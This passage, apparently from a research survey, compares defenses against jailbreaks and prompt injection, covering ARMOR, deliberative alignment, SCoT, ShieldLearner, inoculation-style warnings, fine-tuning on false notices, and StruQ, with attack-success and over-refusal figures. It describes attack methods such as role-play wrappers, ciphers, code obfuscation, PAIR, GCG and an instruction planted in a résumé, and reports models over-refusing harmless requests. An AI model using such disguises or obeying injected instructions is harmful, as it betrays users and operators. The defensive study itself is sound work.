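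One of WIFA's harmless examples asks for a thriller dialogue in which a character explains how to reduce air pollution. The model learns to restate the question and repeat the answer to the plain version, without writing the dialogue. An over-refusal test would not count this as a mistake, because the model answers. Irpan and colleagues raise a similar concern that consistency training may teach models to ignore too much, and they acknowledge that their tests were not exhaustive.

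WildJailbreak's responses instead answer the wrapped prompt itself, so a model trained on them has to follow the fictional frame when the request is harmless and refuse when it isn't. Irpan and colleagues saw something similar after training Gemini on activations. When a jailbreak told the model to play a boastful expert, it stayed in character but gave no usable instructions. When trained on answers instead, it dropped the role and refused.

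## Does it help a model to reason about which strategy is being used?

WIFA and consistency training mostly teach a model to ignore the wrapper around a request, while *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) teaches it to examine the wrapper. Zhao, Ma and colleagues agree that every jailbreak hides a harmful request, but argue that a model will find the request more reliably if it first works out how the attacker hid it. ARMOR therefore combines two levels of defense, because the model names the technique (which the paper calls a "strategy") to recover the intent.

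### From strategy to request

ARMOR is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to reason in a fixed order. Its system prompt contains a library of strategies, each with a name and a definition, and a safety policy covering 14 kinds of harm. Before it answers, the model writes out three steps:

1. Strategy analysis. It summarizes the prompt and picks the strategy from the library that fits best, or notes that there is none.
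2. Intent analysis. It uses that strategy to work out the plain request.
3. Safety analysis. It checks the plain request against the policy.

Given the foreman story, for example, ARMOR should identify a role-based strategy, write down the question about tools for cutting down a stop sign, match it to the policy's entry on vandalism, and refuse. The user sees only the final answer.

To train the model in these steps, the researchers needed prompts labeled with the strategy and the underlying request. They had a language model disguise plain harmful requests using randomly chosen strategies. They also took existing jailbreaks, including some from PAIR and WildJailbreak, and had OpenAI's o3-mini identify the strategy and request in each. Then they gave o3-mini each prompt with the correct labels and had it write the reasoning as if it had worked them out itself. The training set had 15,000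 harmful prompts, 10,000 harmless ones and 25,000 ordinary examples of helpful answers. In a further stage, the model wrote several versions of each step, GPT-4o scored them against the labels, and the researchers trained the model to favor the best versions over the worst.

A model that always saw the same strategy library during training could memorize it and ignore later changes. To make ARMOR read the library, the researchers kept the correct strategy in it for each example but randomly dropped others. A defender can then add a new strategy by editing the system prompt, without retraining. But because the correct strategy was always in the library, ARMOR was never trained on an attack that its library did not cover.

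The labels also create a possible shortcut. Every harmless prompt in the training data is labeled "no strategy used", so the model could learn to refuse whenever it names a strategy. Wu and colleagues wrapped harmless requests to remove this kind of cue. ARMOR answered 86.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, down from 96.8% for the original Qwen, but those questions have no wrapper. Wrapped harmless requests would better test whether ARMOR uses the shortcut.

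### What the strategy step adds

Zhao and colleagues trained another version of ARMOR on data without the strategy step. They also removed parts of the system prompt from the finished model. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful prompts:

| Version | PAIR | WildJailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| Original Qwen, given the library and policy | 8.4% | 43.4% |
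| ARMOR trained without the strategy step | 13.1% | 5.2% |
| ARMOR | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ARMOR, library removed after training | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| ARMOR, library and policy removed after training | 2.8% | 26.3% |

Training clearly matters, because the untrained Qwen still complied with 43.4% of the WildJailbreak attacks when given the same library and policy. The value of the strategy step is less clear. On WildJailbreak, training without the step produced about 94% of the improvement over the original Qwen. On PAIR, training without it made the model barely safer, and adding the step produced more than 80% of the improvement.

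This is the paper's cleanest test of naming strategies, but the step it removes also begins with a summary of the prompt. The model trained without that step therefore had less practice at restating requests and wrote less before deciding, which could exaggerate the value of naming the strategy. The comparison could also understate that value. In the full training data, the intent step starts by reviewing how the attacker used the strategy, so unless the researchers rewrote that part, the comparison model still learned something about strategies.

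Removing the library also had puzzling effects. On WildJailbreak, ARMOR without its library did worse than the version that had never learned the strategy step, so it had apparently come to depend on the library. On PAIR, removing the library made little difference. ARMOR may have memorized the strategies despite the random dropping, or practice at looking for a disguise may help even without the library.

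Zhao and colleagues also argue for having the model identify the strategy because, when ARMOR did so accurately, it tended to identify the request more accurately and give a better final answer. But this would also happen if some attacks were easier to recognize, since that would make every step easier.

### Strategies missing from the library

The researchers next tried four attacks that the library didn't list. The table shows attack success rates:

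| Attack | Disguise | No library | Default library | New strategies added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FlipAttack | Reversed words or letters | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| DarkCite | Fake citations | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Implicit Reference | Indirect mention of the harmful request | 13.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| CodeAttack | Computer code | 20.1% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the new strategies brought every rate to zero, but the default library had already brought them to 1% or less. That library may have already contained strategies similar to these attacks. Its entry on evidence-based persuasion covers appeals to authoritative sources, which fits DarkCite's fake citations well, and "format-based obfuscation" sounds much like CodeAttack. The rates without a library may also be misleadingly high, because ARMOR always had one during training and may behave worse without it than a model trained without one.

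The CodeAttack result is still interesting because this attack left HARC almost no harm signal to strengthen. A model that writes out the request in plain language may create that signal itself, but nobody has compared the two defenses on the same test.

A stricter experiment withheld strategies from training. Zhao and colleagues removed the examples of three strategies, 20.7% of all the strategy examples, retrained ARMOR and attacked it with those strategies:

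| Withheld strategy | Original Qwen | ARMOR, trained on the strategy | ARMOR, strategy withheld | Strategy withheld, then added to the library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coded language | 38% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Role-based prompts | 29% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Format-based obfuscation | 44% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

ARMOR generalized well here, and most of its protection did not depend on having practiced the particular strategy. But the training data probably still contained some examples of the withheld strategy. WildJailbreak's attacks combine several tactics, while ARMOR's training data label each prompt with only one strategy. Removing every prompt labeled as role-based would therefore leave prompts that use role-play but are labeled with another strategy.

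This experiment also lacks a version of ARMOR without the strategy step, so it doesn't show that naming strategies caused the generalization. The earlier ablation removed the step, but it tested the model on attacks from PAIR and WildJailbreak, which had both supplied training attacks. The PAIR test prompts were not in the training set, but the model had trained on others made by the same method. Combining the two experiments, by removing the strategy step and testing on unfamiliar attacks, would answer the question much better than either does alone.

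Comparisons with other reasoning defenses have a similar problem. STAR-1, which also starts from Qwen2.5-7B, learned to reason about safety policies from about 1,000 examples. It complied with 40.0% of the WildJailbreak attacks. ARMOR complied with 0.3%, but it was trained on 50 times as much data, including attacks from WildJailbreak.

Two automated attacks that were less familiar to ARMOR, and that adapted to each model's replies, succeeded against it on 4% and 8% of 50 harmful requests, compared with 44% and 66% against OpenAI's o1. The attackers could not see ARMOR's reasoning or system prompt, which is realistic for many commercial services. But anyone who obtained the library would know which strategies the defense covers. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both far smaller than frontier models.

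### Reasoning about rules instead of tricks

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to consult safety rules before answering, without giving them a list of attack strategies. OpenAI first put the relevant rules in a model's system prompt and had it reason about them while answering. It then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned on the reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn both the rules and how to apply them. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. A second model with access to the rules helped score the answers.

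In OpenAI's example, a user asks in ROT13 for help avoiding the police. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, finds the relevant rule and refuses. Its ability to read ROT13 helped it find the request, though Wei and colleagues had seen that ability as a future weakness. OpenAI reports that o1 generalizes well to unfamiliar safety problems and gets better results than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. But those models differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

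Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained Llama models on 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples, with no jailbreaks. One version learned ordinary refusals. The other learned to reason step by step, reflect on its reasoning, give itself a safety score and base its final response on that score. GPT-4o wrote the responses for both. The attack success rates were:

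| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher-themed prompts | 58.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| PAIR | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | 58.0% |
| PAIR, with a guideline about roles | 96.0% | 14.0% | 84.0% | 4.0% |

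Since neither version saw a jailbreak in training, the improvement can't come from a better selection of attacks. The researchers think the models already contain the knowledge needed to refuse, but that ordinary refusal training fails to draw it out. As evidence, they sampled up to 128 answers to each attack and counted the attack as stopped if any answer was safe. Attack success rates fell sharply, but this measure is very lenient, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would almost always refuse at least once in 128 tries. The direct comparison in the table is much better evidence.

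The experiment in the last row comes closest to testing whether naming a trick adds anything to reasoning. The researchers saw that most successful PAIR attacks invented a role or a scenario, so they added a guideline about roles to the prompt. The guideline helped the reasoning models greatly, the larger refusal-trained model only a little and the smaller one not at all. Like ARMOR's results, this suggests that a description of a technique is most useful to a model that has learned to reason with it. But the researchers wrote the guideline after looking at attacks that had worked, so the results show how well a defender can repair a known weakness, not how the models would handle a new one. They measured helpfulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, which would not reveal whether the guideline made the models refuse harmless role-play.

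The content of the model's reasoning also mattered. In a smaller experiment, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 30.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning alone, about the same as with ordinary refusal training (31.5%). Adding reflection and a safety score reduced this to 11.0%, but the model still sometimes answered requests it had given the worst possible score. Requiring the final response to follow from the score lowered the rate to 4.5%. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, with correct reasoning before unsafe answers and incorrect reasoning before safe ones. Its training method therefore weights the reasoning and the answer separately. ARMOR, too, could name the right strategy and still give an unsafe response.

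### Reasoning or more varied attacks?

Safety Chain-of-Thought, or SCoT, makes it possible to separate the effect of reasoning from that of varied training attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, rewrote harmful requests in slang and dialect, and added role-play and several kinds of persuasion. They taught the model to summarize what the user wants, say which category of harm it falls into, and then refuse. The model never names the strategy. They also trained versions without the rewritten requests or without the reasoning. Averaged over three groups of attacks, the success rates were:

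| Model and attacks | Original | Reasoning only | Varied attacks only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, role-play, persuasion and technical terms | 27.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B, translations | 37.0% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, distractions and rules about the answer's form | 76.0% | 0.6% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role-play, persuasion and technical terms | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
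| Llama-3.1-8B, translations | 22.8% | 4.0% | 14.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distractions and rules about the answer's form | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Varied attacks helped slightly more than reasoning against role-play and persuasion, which the rewritten requests covered. Reasoning helped more against translations and rules about the form of the answer, which the rewritten requests did not cover. Yang and colleagues credit the varied attacks with stopping prompts that forbid refusals or dictate a style, but their results suggest that reasoning helped more. On Mistral, an attack that forbids refusals succeeded 9% of the time without the reasoning and 0% of the time without the varied attacks.

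This pattern supports the view that reasoning about intent, even without naming strategies, generalizes further than training on varied attacks. But the researchers checked for side effects only with mathematics and general-knowledge tests, so some of the resistance may come from over-refusal. When they left harmless examples out of the training data, the model stopped nearly every attack but scored zero on both tests.

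In Answer-Then-Check, the model privately drafts a short summary of the answer it would give, checks the summary against safety rules, and then either answers or refuses. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that a disguised request may be hard to recognize until the model begins to answer it. With their method, the model does not need to identify the strategy or even restate the request.

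Cao and colleagues compared Answer-Then-Check with their own version of deliberative alignment, which checks the prompt instead of a draft answer. They trained both models on the same requests. Persuasive prompts succeeded 3.2% of the time against Answer-Then-Check and 4.5% against deliberative alignment. For prompts that PAIR had developed against a different model, the rates were 10.2% and 15.3%. Both models answered 97.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. This version of deliberative alignment did not use reinforcement learning, so the results are only weak evidence about OpenAI's own models.

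The difference between these two kinds of reasoning is small compared with the difference between either one and ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B trained on WildJailbreak's usual responses complied with 24.0% of the persuasive prompts and 55.3% of the PAIR prompts. That comparison favors the reasoning methods, because Cao and colleagues had added attacks from PAIR, persuasion and a third method to their training data. When they kept only the WildJailbreak examples, Answer-Then-Check still did better than ordinary training, with 63,000 examples instead of 262,000. Restoring the other three kinds of attack improved resistance to two methods that were not in the training data, so variety helped even a model that had learned to reason.

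Reinforcement learning also helped, reducing the success rate of PAIR attacks aimed directly at the Llama version from 30.4% to 3.2%. The classifier that judged these answers had also supplied the training reward, but the reductions were also large when measured with two other classifiers. ARMOR's three reasoning steps may therefore matter less than how thoroughly a developer trains the model to act on them.

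### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

All these methods rely on the assumption that what a model writes before answering affects its decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this assumption on four open-weight reasoning models. They trained probes on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. The probes predicted, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the model would eventually refuse.

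The researchers also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled several final answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Some of the reasoning appeared to weigh both sides, switching between reasons to refuse and reasons to comply, but about 74% of these switches came when nearly all sampled answers already agreed. Ri and colleagues note that early predictability isn't necessarily a fault, because some requests are obvious from the start. But turning reasoning on did not consistently improve any of the four models on both harmful and harmless prompts, which is more worrying.

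Training models to reason about safety didn't reliably fix this. On Qwen3-8B, six such methods, including STAR-1, lowered the attack success rate from 86.9% to between 30.9% and 57.0%, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to between 28.0% and 45.5%. On gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 did the opposite, lowering over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%. These figures look much worse than those in the papers that introduced other reasoning defenses, partly because the harmful prompts came from deliberately difficult benchmarks.

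ARMOR was not among the six methods, and its reasoning has a more rigid structure, but these findings still suggest two ways its strategy step could work. The model may use the name it just wrote to find the request. Alternatively, training on strategy names may change how the model reads a prompt, so that it is already more likely to refuse before it writes the name. Removing the library made ARMOR less safe on WildJailbreak, but that result fits both explanations because the model reads the library before it starts to reason.

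To test whether the benefit comes from the written strategy analysis or from training, a researcher could replace the analysis with a wrong one partway through the model's answer and let the model continue. If it then missed the harmful request, it would be relying on the written analysis. If it still refused, the benefit would come mainly from training, and a developer might be able to save time by leaving the strategy step out of the model's answers.

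## Can describing the tricks help without retraining the model?

ARMOR could use its library of strategies because Zhao and colleagues had trained it to. Many developers can't retrain the model they use, and others may need protection before they could finish retraining, but both can still describe the tricks in the model's prompt. Psychologists have tried much the same thing on people, and their experiments raise two questions that also matter for models: whether a lesson about some tricks helps against other kinds of deception, and whether it makes the learner suspicious of everything.

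### Teaching people the trick

Inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, holds that people resist a misleading argument better after seeing a weakened version of it. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then explains what is wrong with the argument. Psychologists call it issue-based if it refutes a single falsehood and technique-based if it exposes a method that many falsehoods share. This resembles the distinction between instance-level and technique-level defenses. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short technique-based videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. Each video gives a warning, explains the trick and shows a harmless, made-up example of it.

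In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested whether explaining a trick with an example from one subject would protect people from it on another. They asked 714 Americans to estimate what percentage of scientists agree that humans are warming the climate. The average estimate was 68.9% among people who had not read a news article that gave equal space to climate scientists and to scientists who reject this view, and 63.5% among people who had just read it. Another group read the same article after learning how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public about the science on smoking. Their average estimate was 70.0%, so the explanation canceled the article's effect.

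Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree worked better, raising the average to 86.1%. But that message gave people the answer to the question, and it would hardly help anyone facing a staged debate about vaccines.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) tested how well such lessons generalize using *Bad News*, an online game in which players spend about 15 minutes building a fake-news empire and learn six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. In one experiment, 1,216 players rated real examples of misinformation, nearly all of which used a technique from the game, before and after playing. The average reliability rating fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.37 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes). In the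 other, 968 players judged false headlines that did not explicitly use any of the six techniques, and the average accuracy rating fell from 2.52 to 2.41, an effect size of 0.10.

On these figures, about a quarter of the effect carried over to falsehoods without the tricks, though even that is uncertain. The drop appeared with only one of the two sets of headlines. Participants in the two experiments also answered different questions about different material, and neither experiment had a group that skipped the game. The headlines used none of the listed tricks, but they didn't use a new one either, so this wasn't quite a test on a held-out family. The researchers left for future work the question of whether a lesson about, for example, conspiracy theories also protects people against impersonation.

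Later trials did include control groups. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (2025) describes three randomized trials of a similar game, with 2,326 participants in total. Players became better than the control group at telling vaccine misinformation from other content.

Critics object that these games may only make people call more news false, whether or not it is. *Bad News* players did rate real news as slightly less reliable after the game (5.18, down from 5.35). Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) replied with a new analysis of 33 experiments and 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They measured how well people distinguished reliable and unreliable news separately from their general tendency to distrust both. Games and videos improved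 people's ability to tell the two apart without increasing their general distrust. The critics' analysis covered only eight studies, as the psychologist Tom Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. The larger analysis is more convincing, although van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who co-wrote it, helped develop some of these interventions.

### A single sentence or a summary

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, an early attempt to make language models resist persuasion, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared three defenses. The simplest was a sentence in the system prompt telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two used a second model to reduce each prompt to its core request before passing it to the chatbot. One of these summarizers was GPT-4, given instructions but no extra training. The other was GPT-3.5, fine-tuned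 on persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them.

They tested the defenses on persuasive prompts and on two attacks that had played no part in the fine-tuning, PAIR and GCG. The table shows attack success rates against GPT-3.5:

| Defense | Persuasive prompts | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94% | 42% | 86% |
| One-sentence instruction | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Untuned summarizer | 42% | 8% | 8% |
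| Tuned summarizer | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Zeng and colleagues took the tuned summarizer's success against PAIR and GCG as a hint that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. But the untuned summarizer did almost as well against both attacks without being trained on persuasion. A simpler explanation is that a summary leaves out whatever surrounds the request, including GCG's meaningless strings. Tuning made more difference on GPT-4, where PAIR's success rate fell from 54% to 20% with the untuned summarizer and to 6% with the tuned one. Tuning helped most against the persuasive prompts themselves.

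Both summarizers made GPT-4 much less useful. Its score on MT-bench, a test of how well a model answers ordinary requests, fell from 8.97 to 6.51 with the untuned summarizer and to 6.65 with the tuned one, presumably because the summaries left out details that the user wanted. The one-sentence instruction lowered the score only to 8.85.

These models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The one-sentence instruction stopped every PAIR and GCG attack on GPT-3.5 without explaining any technique. So if a long description of tricks improves a model's resistance in a later experiment, we need to know whether a short, general warning would have done the same.

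### A list of techniques for a detector

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) tested a much longer description. Forty-eight students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. The researchers sorted the students' techniques into a taxonomy of seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, with more specific techniques under each. They then showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, and asked whether the user was attempting one. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it in the prompt.

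GPT-5 caught 58 of the 91 jailbreaks both with and without the taxonomy, and missed 18 both times. It caught 13 only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference and the conversations were independent, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The taxonomy very probably changed GPT-5's verdicts, but that doesn't mean it improved them. Every conversation was a jailbreak, so a prompt that made GPT-5 suspicious of all users would have scored even better. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same event, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have against new attacks.

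There is also reason to doubt that GPT-5 became good at recognizing techniques. When Giarrusso and colleagues asked it to name the techniques that made an attack work, it found on average 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The largest gain in detection, 29.4 percentage points, came on attempts to make the model state falsehoods. Not everyone would call that a jailbreak, but the taxonomy lists planting false facts in a conversation as a technique. GPT-5 may have learned more about what the researchers counted as a jailbreak than about how to recognize the techniques used in one.

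### A library that the defender's model writes

Ni, Wang and Wang (2025), in *ShieldLearner*, describe a system that writes its own descriptions and updates them without retraining the model:

1. A language model reads known attacks and stores the patterns it finds. Each entry contains a name, an explanation and a typical example.
2. When an attack gets past the system, the model revises a general set of rules for analyzing prompts.
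3. When the system catches an attack, the model rewrites the attack to make it harder to detect, and learns from any version that gets through.
4. For each new prompt, the system retrieves up to five similar patterns and uses them, together with the rules, to decide whether the prompt is risky.

Popular jailbreaks were too easy to show whether any of this helped. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped nearly all of them even after the researchers removed both the patterns and the learned rules. Ni and colleagues therefore assembled 483 jailbreaks with better-hidden intent, along with 210 harmless prompts. The results for GPT-4o were:

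| Defense | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.5% | 18.1% |
| Instructions to analyze the user's intent | 54.9% | 32.9% |
| Examples of jailbreaks in the prompt | 42.4% | 27.1% |
| ShieldLearner | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| ShieldLearner without the patterns | 16.8% | 27.6% |
| ShieldLearner without the learned rules | 22.4% | 20.5% |

The full system stopped more attacks than either the instructions or the examples alone, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4o did with no defense. This is better evidence than the Sapienza result, which could have come from the model simply becoming more suspicious of all prompts. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system cut the attack success rate from 89.4% to 28.2% and barely changed how often the model refused harmless prompts.

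The patterns did more to prevent false alarms than to stop attacks. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the retrieved patterns may describe harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The system extracted its patterns from material that included 300 harmless prompts. A useful library may therefore need to describe the honest uses of a technique as well as its abuse.

Even so, the patterns sometimes seem to have made the system too cautious. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a crime novel scene in which an arrested man considers bribing the police but decides to do the right thing. The system flagged the request only with the patterns. Ni and colleagues present this as a successful detection, though many readers would call it a false alarm.

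The comparison with examples in the prompt also gives ShieldLearner an advantage. Its patterns came from 858 attack prompts, many more than a developer would normally put in a prompt, and its rules came from 100 others. Some of this material came from the same two collections as the hard test, so the test did not hold out any attack family. The researchers could have tested whether descriptions beat examples by storing the 858 attacks as plain text and retrieving the most similar ones in the same way. Retrieval is also weak against new techniques, because the system has only its general rules to use if nothing in the library resembles the prompt.

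### Warnings and examples for models that act

The most thorough comparison of warnings and examples deals with deception, not jailbreaks. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models false notices, such as one saying that a bank had locked the user's account. Each model rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice demanded, such as sending a payment or entering a code on a website. The models had simulated tools for web forms, payments, messages and calendars. Each of the 196 false notices had a legitimate counterpart from the same fictional organization, so the researchers could also count how many useful actions a defense prevented.

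Before some of the trials, the researchers gave the models one of these messages:

- The forewarning, 44 words long, told the model that urgent administrative deadlines, account verification and fee payments are common pretexts for fraud. It also told the model to check any such claim through an independent official channel before acting.
- The prebunks, 196 to 214 words long, combined a warning and an example of misleading content with a refutation. The template for the refutation asked for an explanation of why such content is unreliable and how to resist it. One prebunk used examples written as reports. The other used examples that told the reader to do something, as the false notices did.
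- An unrelated message of 196 words served as a control for length.

The forewarning therefore described tricks without showing one, while the prebunks offered both a description and examples. The experiment tests whether examples add anything to a description, but it can't show how well examples work alone. The table gives the percentage of notices on which each model acted:

| Model | Harmful: no message | Harmful: unrelated message | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: prebunk, report | Harmful: prebunk, instruction | Legitimate: no message | Legitimate: forewarning |
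|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 74 | 53 | 62 | 63 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 87 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 73 | 52 | 56 | 57 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29 | 29 | 7 | 16 | 11 | 89 | 48 |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points on four models and had no clear effect on Qwen. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model, even when its examples had the same form as the false notices.

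The forewarning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%, so the model lost nearly two legitimate actions for each harmful one it avoided. The ratio would be worse for anyone who receives more real notices than false ones. Gemma-2-27B lost much less, with legitimate actions falling 7 points and harmful ones 20. The setup may explain part of the loss in legitimate actions. The forewarning included advice to verify claims, but none of the four tools could do that, so a model that followed the advice literally had to decline.

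The forewarning seemed to work best against the tricks it named. When the false notices asked for credentials or payments, the forewarning cut harmful actions from 34% to 6% on Gemma-2-27B and from 48% to 19% on Llama. When the notices announced changed schedules, locations or procedures, the rates fell only from 98% to 82% on Gemma and from 93% to 75% on Llama. But requests for passwords and money are also more obviously risky, and a notice alone isn't enough to establish whether an office has really moved. Even without the forewarning, Gemini refused every false request for credentials or payments. On the other notices, the forewarning reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 48% to 12%.

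Reminding the model of the credibility rating it had just given, without describing any trick, reduced harmful actions by about as much on average as the forewarning did. Asking for the rating also reduced harmful actions, which rose by 15 points on average when Kanaan and colleagues left that step out. The content of a warning may therefore matter less than getting the model to consider credibility before it acts.

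The models already distrusted many of the notices. With no message, they still carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests based on notices they had rated 3 or lower. The forewarning and both prebunks made all five models better at rating false notices below legitimate ones, including Qwen, which still acted on nearly all the false ones. Describing a trick can therefore improve a model's judgment without changing what it does.

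### An example with the trick labeled

In an earlier experiment with 20 false notices, Kanaan and colleagues tried a message closer to technique-based inoculation. It added one invented example to the forewarning and named the tricks in it, "procedural confusion" and "manufactured urgency". The harmful and legitimate action rates were:

| Model | Harmful: forewarning | Harmful: with labeled example | Legitimate: forewarning | Legitimate: with labeled example |
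|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-27B | 44% | 23% | 91% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 32% | 44% | 60% |

The labeled example clearly helped Gemma-2-27B, which had taken 77% of the harmful actions with no message. On Llama, the forewarning prevented more harm but also blocked more legitimate actions, so neither message is clearly better. On Gemma-2-9B, the two did about equally well against harmful requests, at 38% and 36%. The researchers do not explain why the labeled example helped the largest model. The message's length can't be the reason, because an unrelated message of almost the same length left that model's harmful actions at 74%. But the researchers did not test the example without its labels, so the benefit could have come from the example itself or from the labels.

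### Training on the notices instead

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 new false notices and 249 legitimate ones. For every false notice, the model learned to take no action and give the same one-sentence refusal. The refusal called the message false or a possible scam but named no technique, so this was instance-level training. They also trained a control version of each model for the same length of time on legitimate notices only.

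The test used 204 real attacks, made up of false claims from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages. None of them came from the generator that had written the training notices. These are the harmful action rates, averaged over three training runs for the two fine-tuned versions:

| Model and procedure | Original | Control | Trained on false notices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, credibility rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
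| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma, credibility rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on legitimate requests alone made both models more willing to carry out harmful ones. Adding false notices more than reversed this when the model rated credibility first, and the protection carried over from invented notices to real attacks. On the same attacks, the report-style prebunk reduced the original Llama's rate only to 56.4% and Gemma's to 85.3%. Plain training examples therefore protected these two models much better than a description with examples in the prompt. But without the rating step, Llama's results varied so much between training runs that the researchers could not rule out that the training had no effect. The training and the test also used the same four tools.

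With the rating step, the trained Llama still carried out 96.6% of legitimate requests, but Gemma's rate fell from 97.5% before training to 83.9%. Adding the prebunk to the trained models cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% on Llama and 7.4% on Gemma. It also cut legitimate actions, to 76.0% and 71.6%, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining the prebunk with training.

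## Does the answer change for prompt injection?

In the tests with false notices, the user asked the model to do what the notice required. In a typical prompt injection, the user asks for something else, and the instruction comes from material the model reads while doing that task. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé telling a screening model to print 10, the top score. The instruction is harmless in itself, and the attacker is whoever wrote the data, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

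Whether text is a prompt injection depends on who gave the instruction, so a defender can teach a model a rule about sources instead of teaching it to recognize the tricks in injected text. The rule is to follow instructions from the developer and the user, and to treat everything else as material to work on. Because the rule doesn't mention techniques, a new technique shouldn't matter to a model that has really learned it.

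A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. A developer can mark where the instructions end and the data begins, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions that appear in the data. Early telephone networks had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so callers could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which a language model doesn't have.

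### Marking the boundary

StruQ, the defense that Chen and colleagues built, combines a filter with fine-tuning:

1. A program in front of the model puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary.
2. The researchers take an ordinary training set of instructions, data and good answers, and leave half of it unchanged.
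3. In a quarter of the examples, they add an instruction from another example to the data. In the remaining quarter, they first add a fake answer, as if the original task were finished, and then the new instruction.
4. They fine-tune a base model to answer only the original instruction.

The planted instructions come from the same collection as the legitimate ones, so the model can't use wording to identify which to ignore. WIFA's balanced wrappers serve a similar purpose.

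The researchers tested StruQ on many attacks that it had not seen in training. The table includes TAP, in which a language model rewrites the injection to suit each task, and GCG. It shows attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
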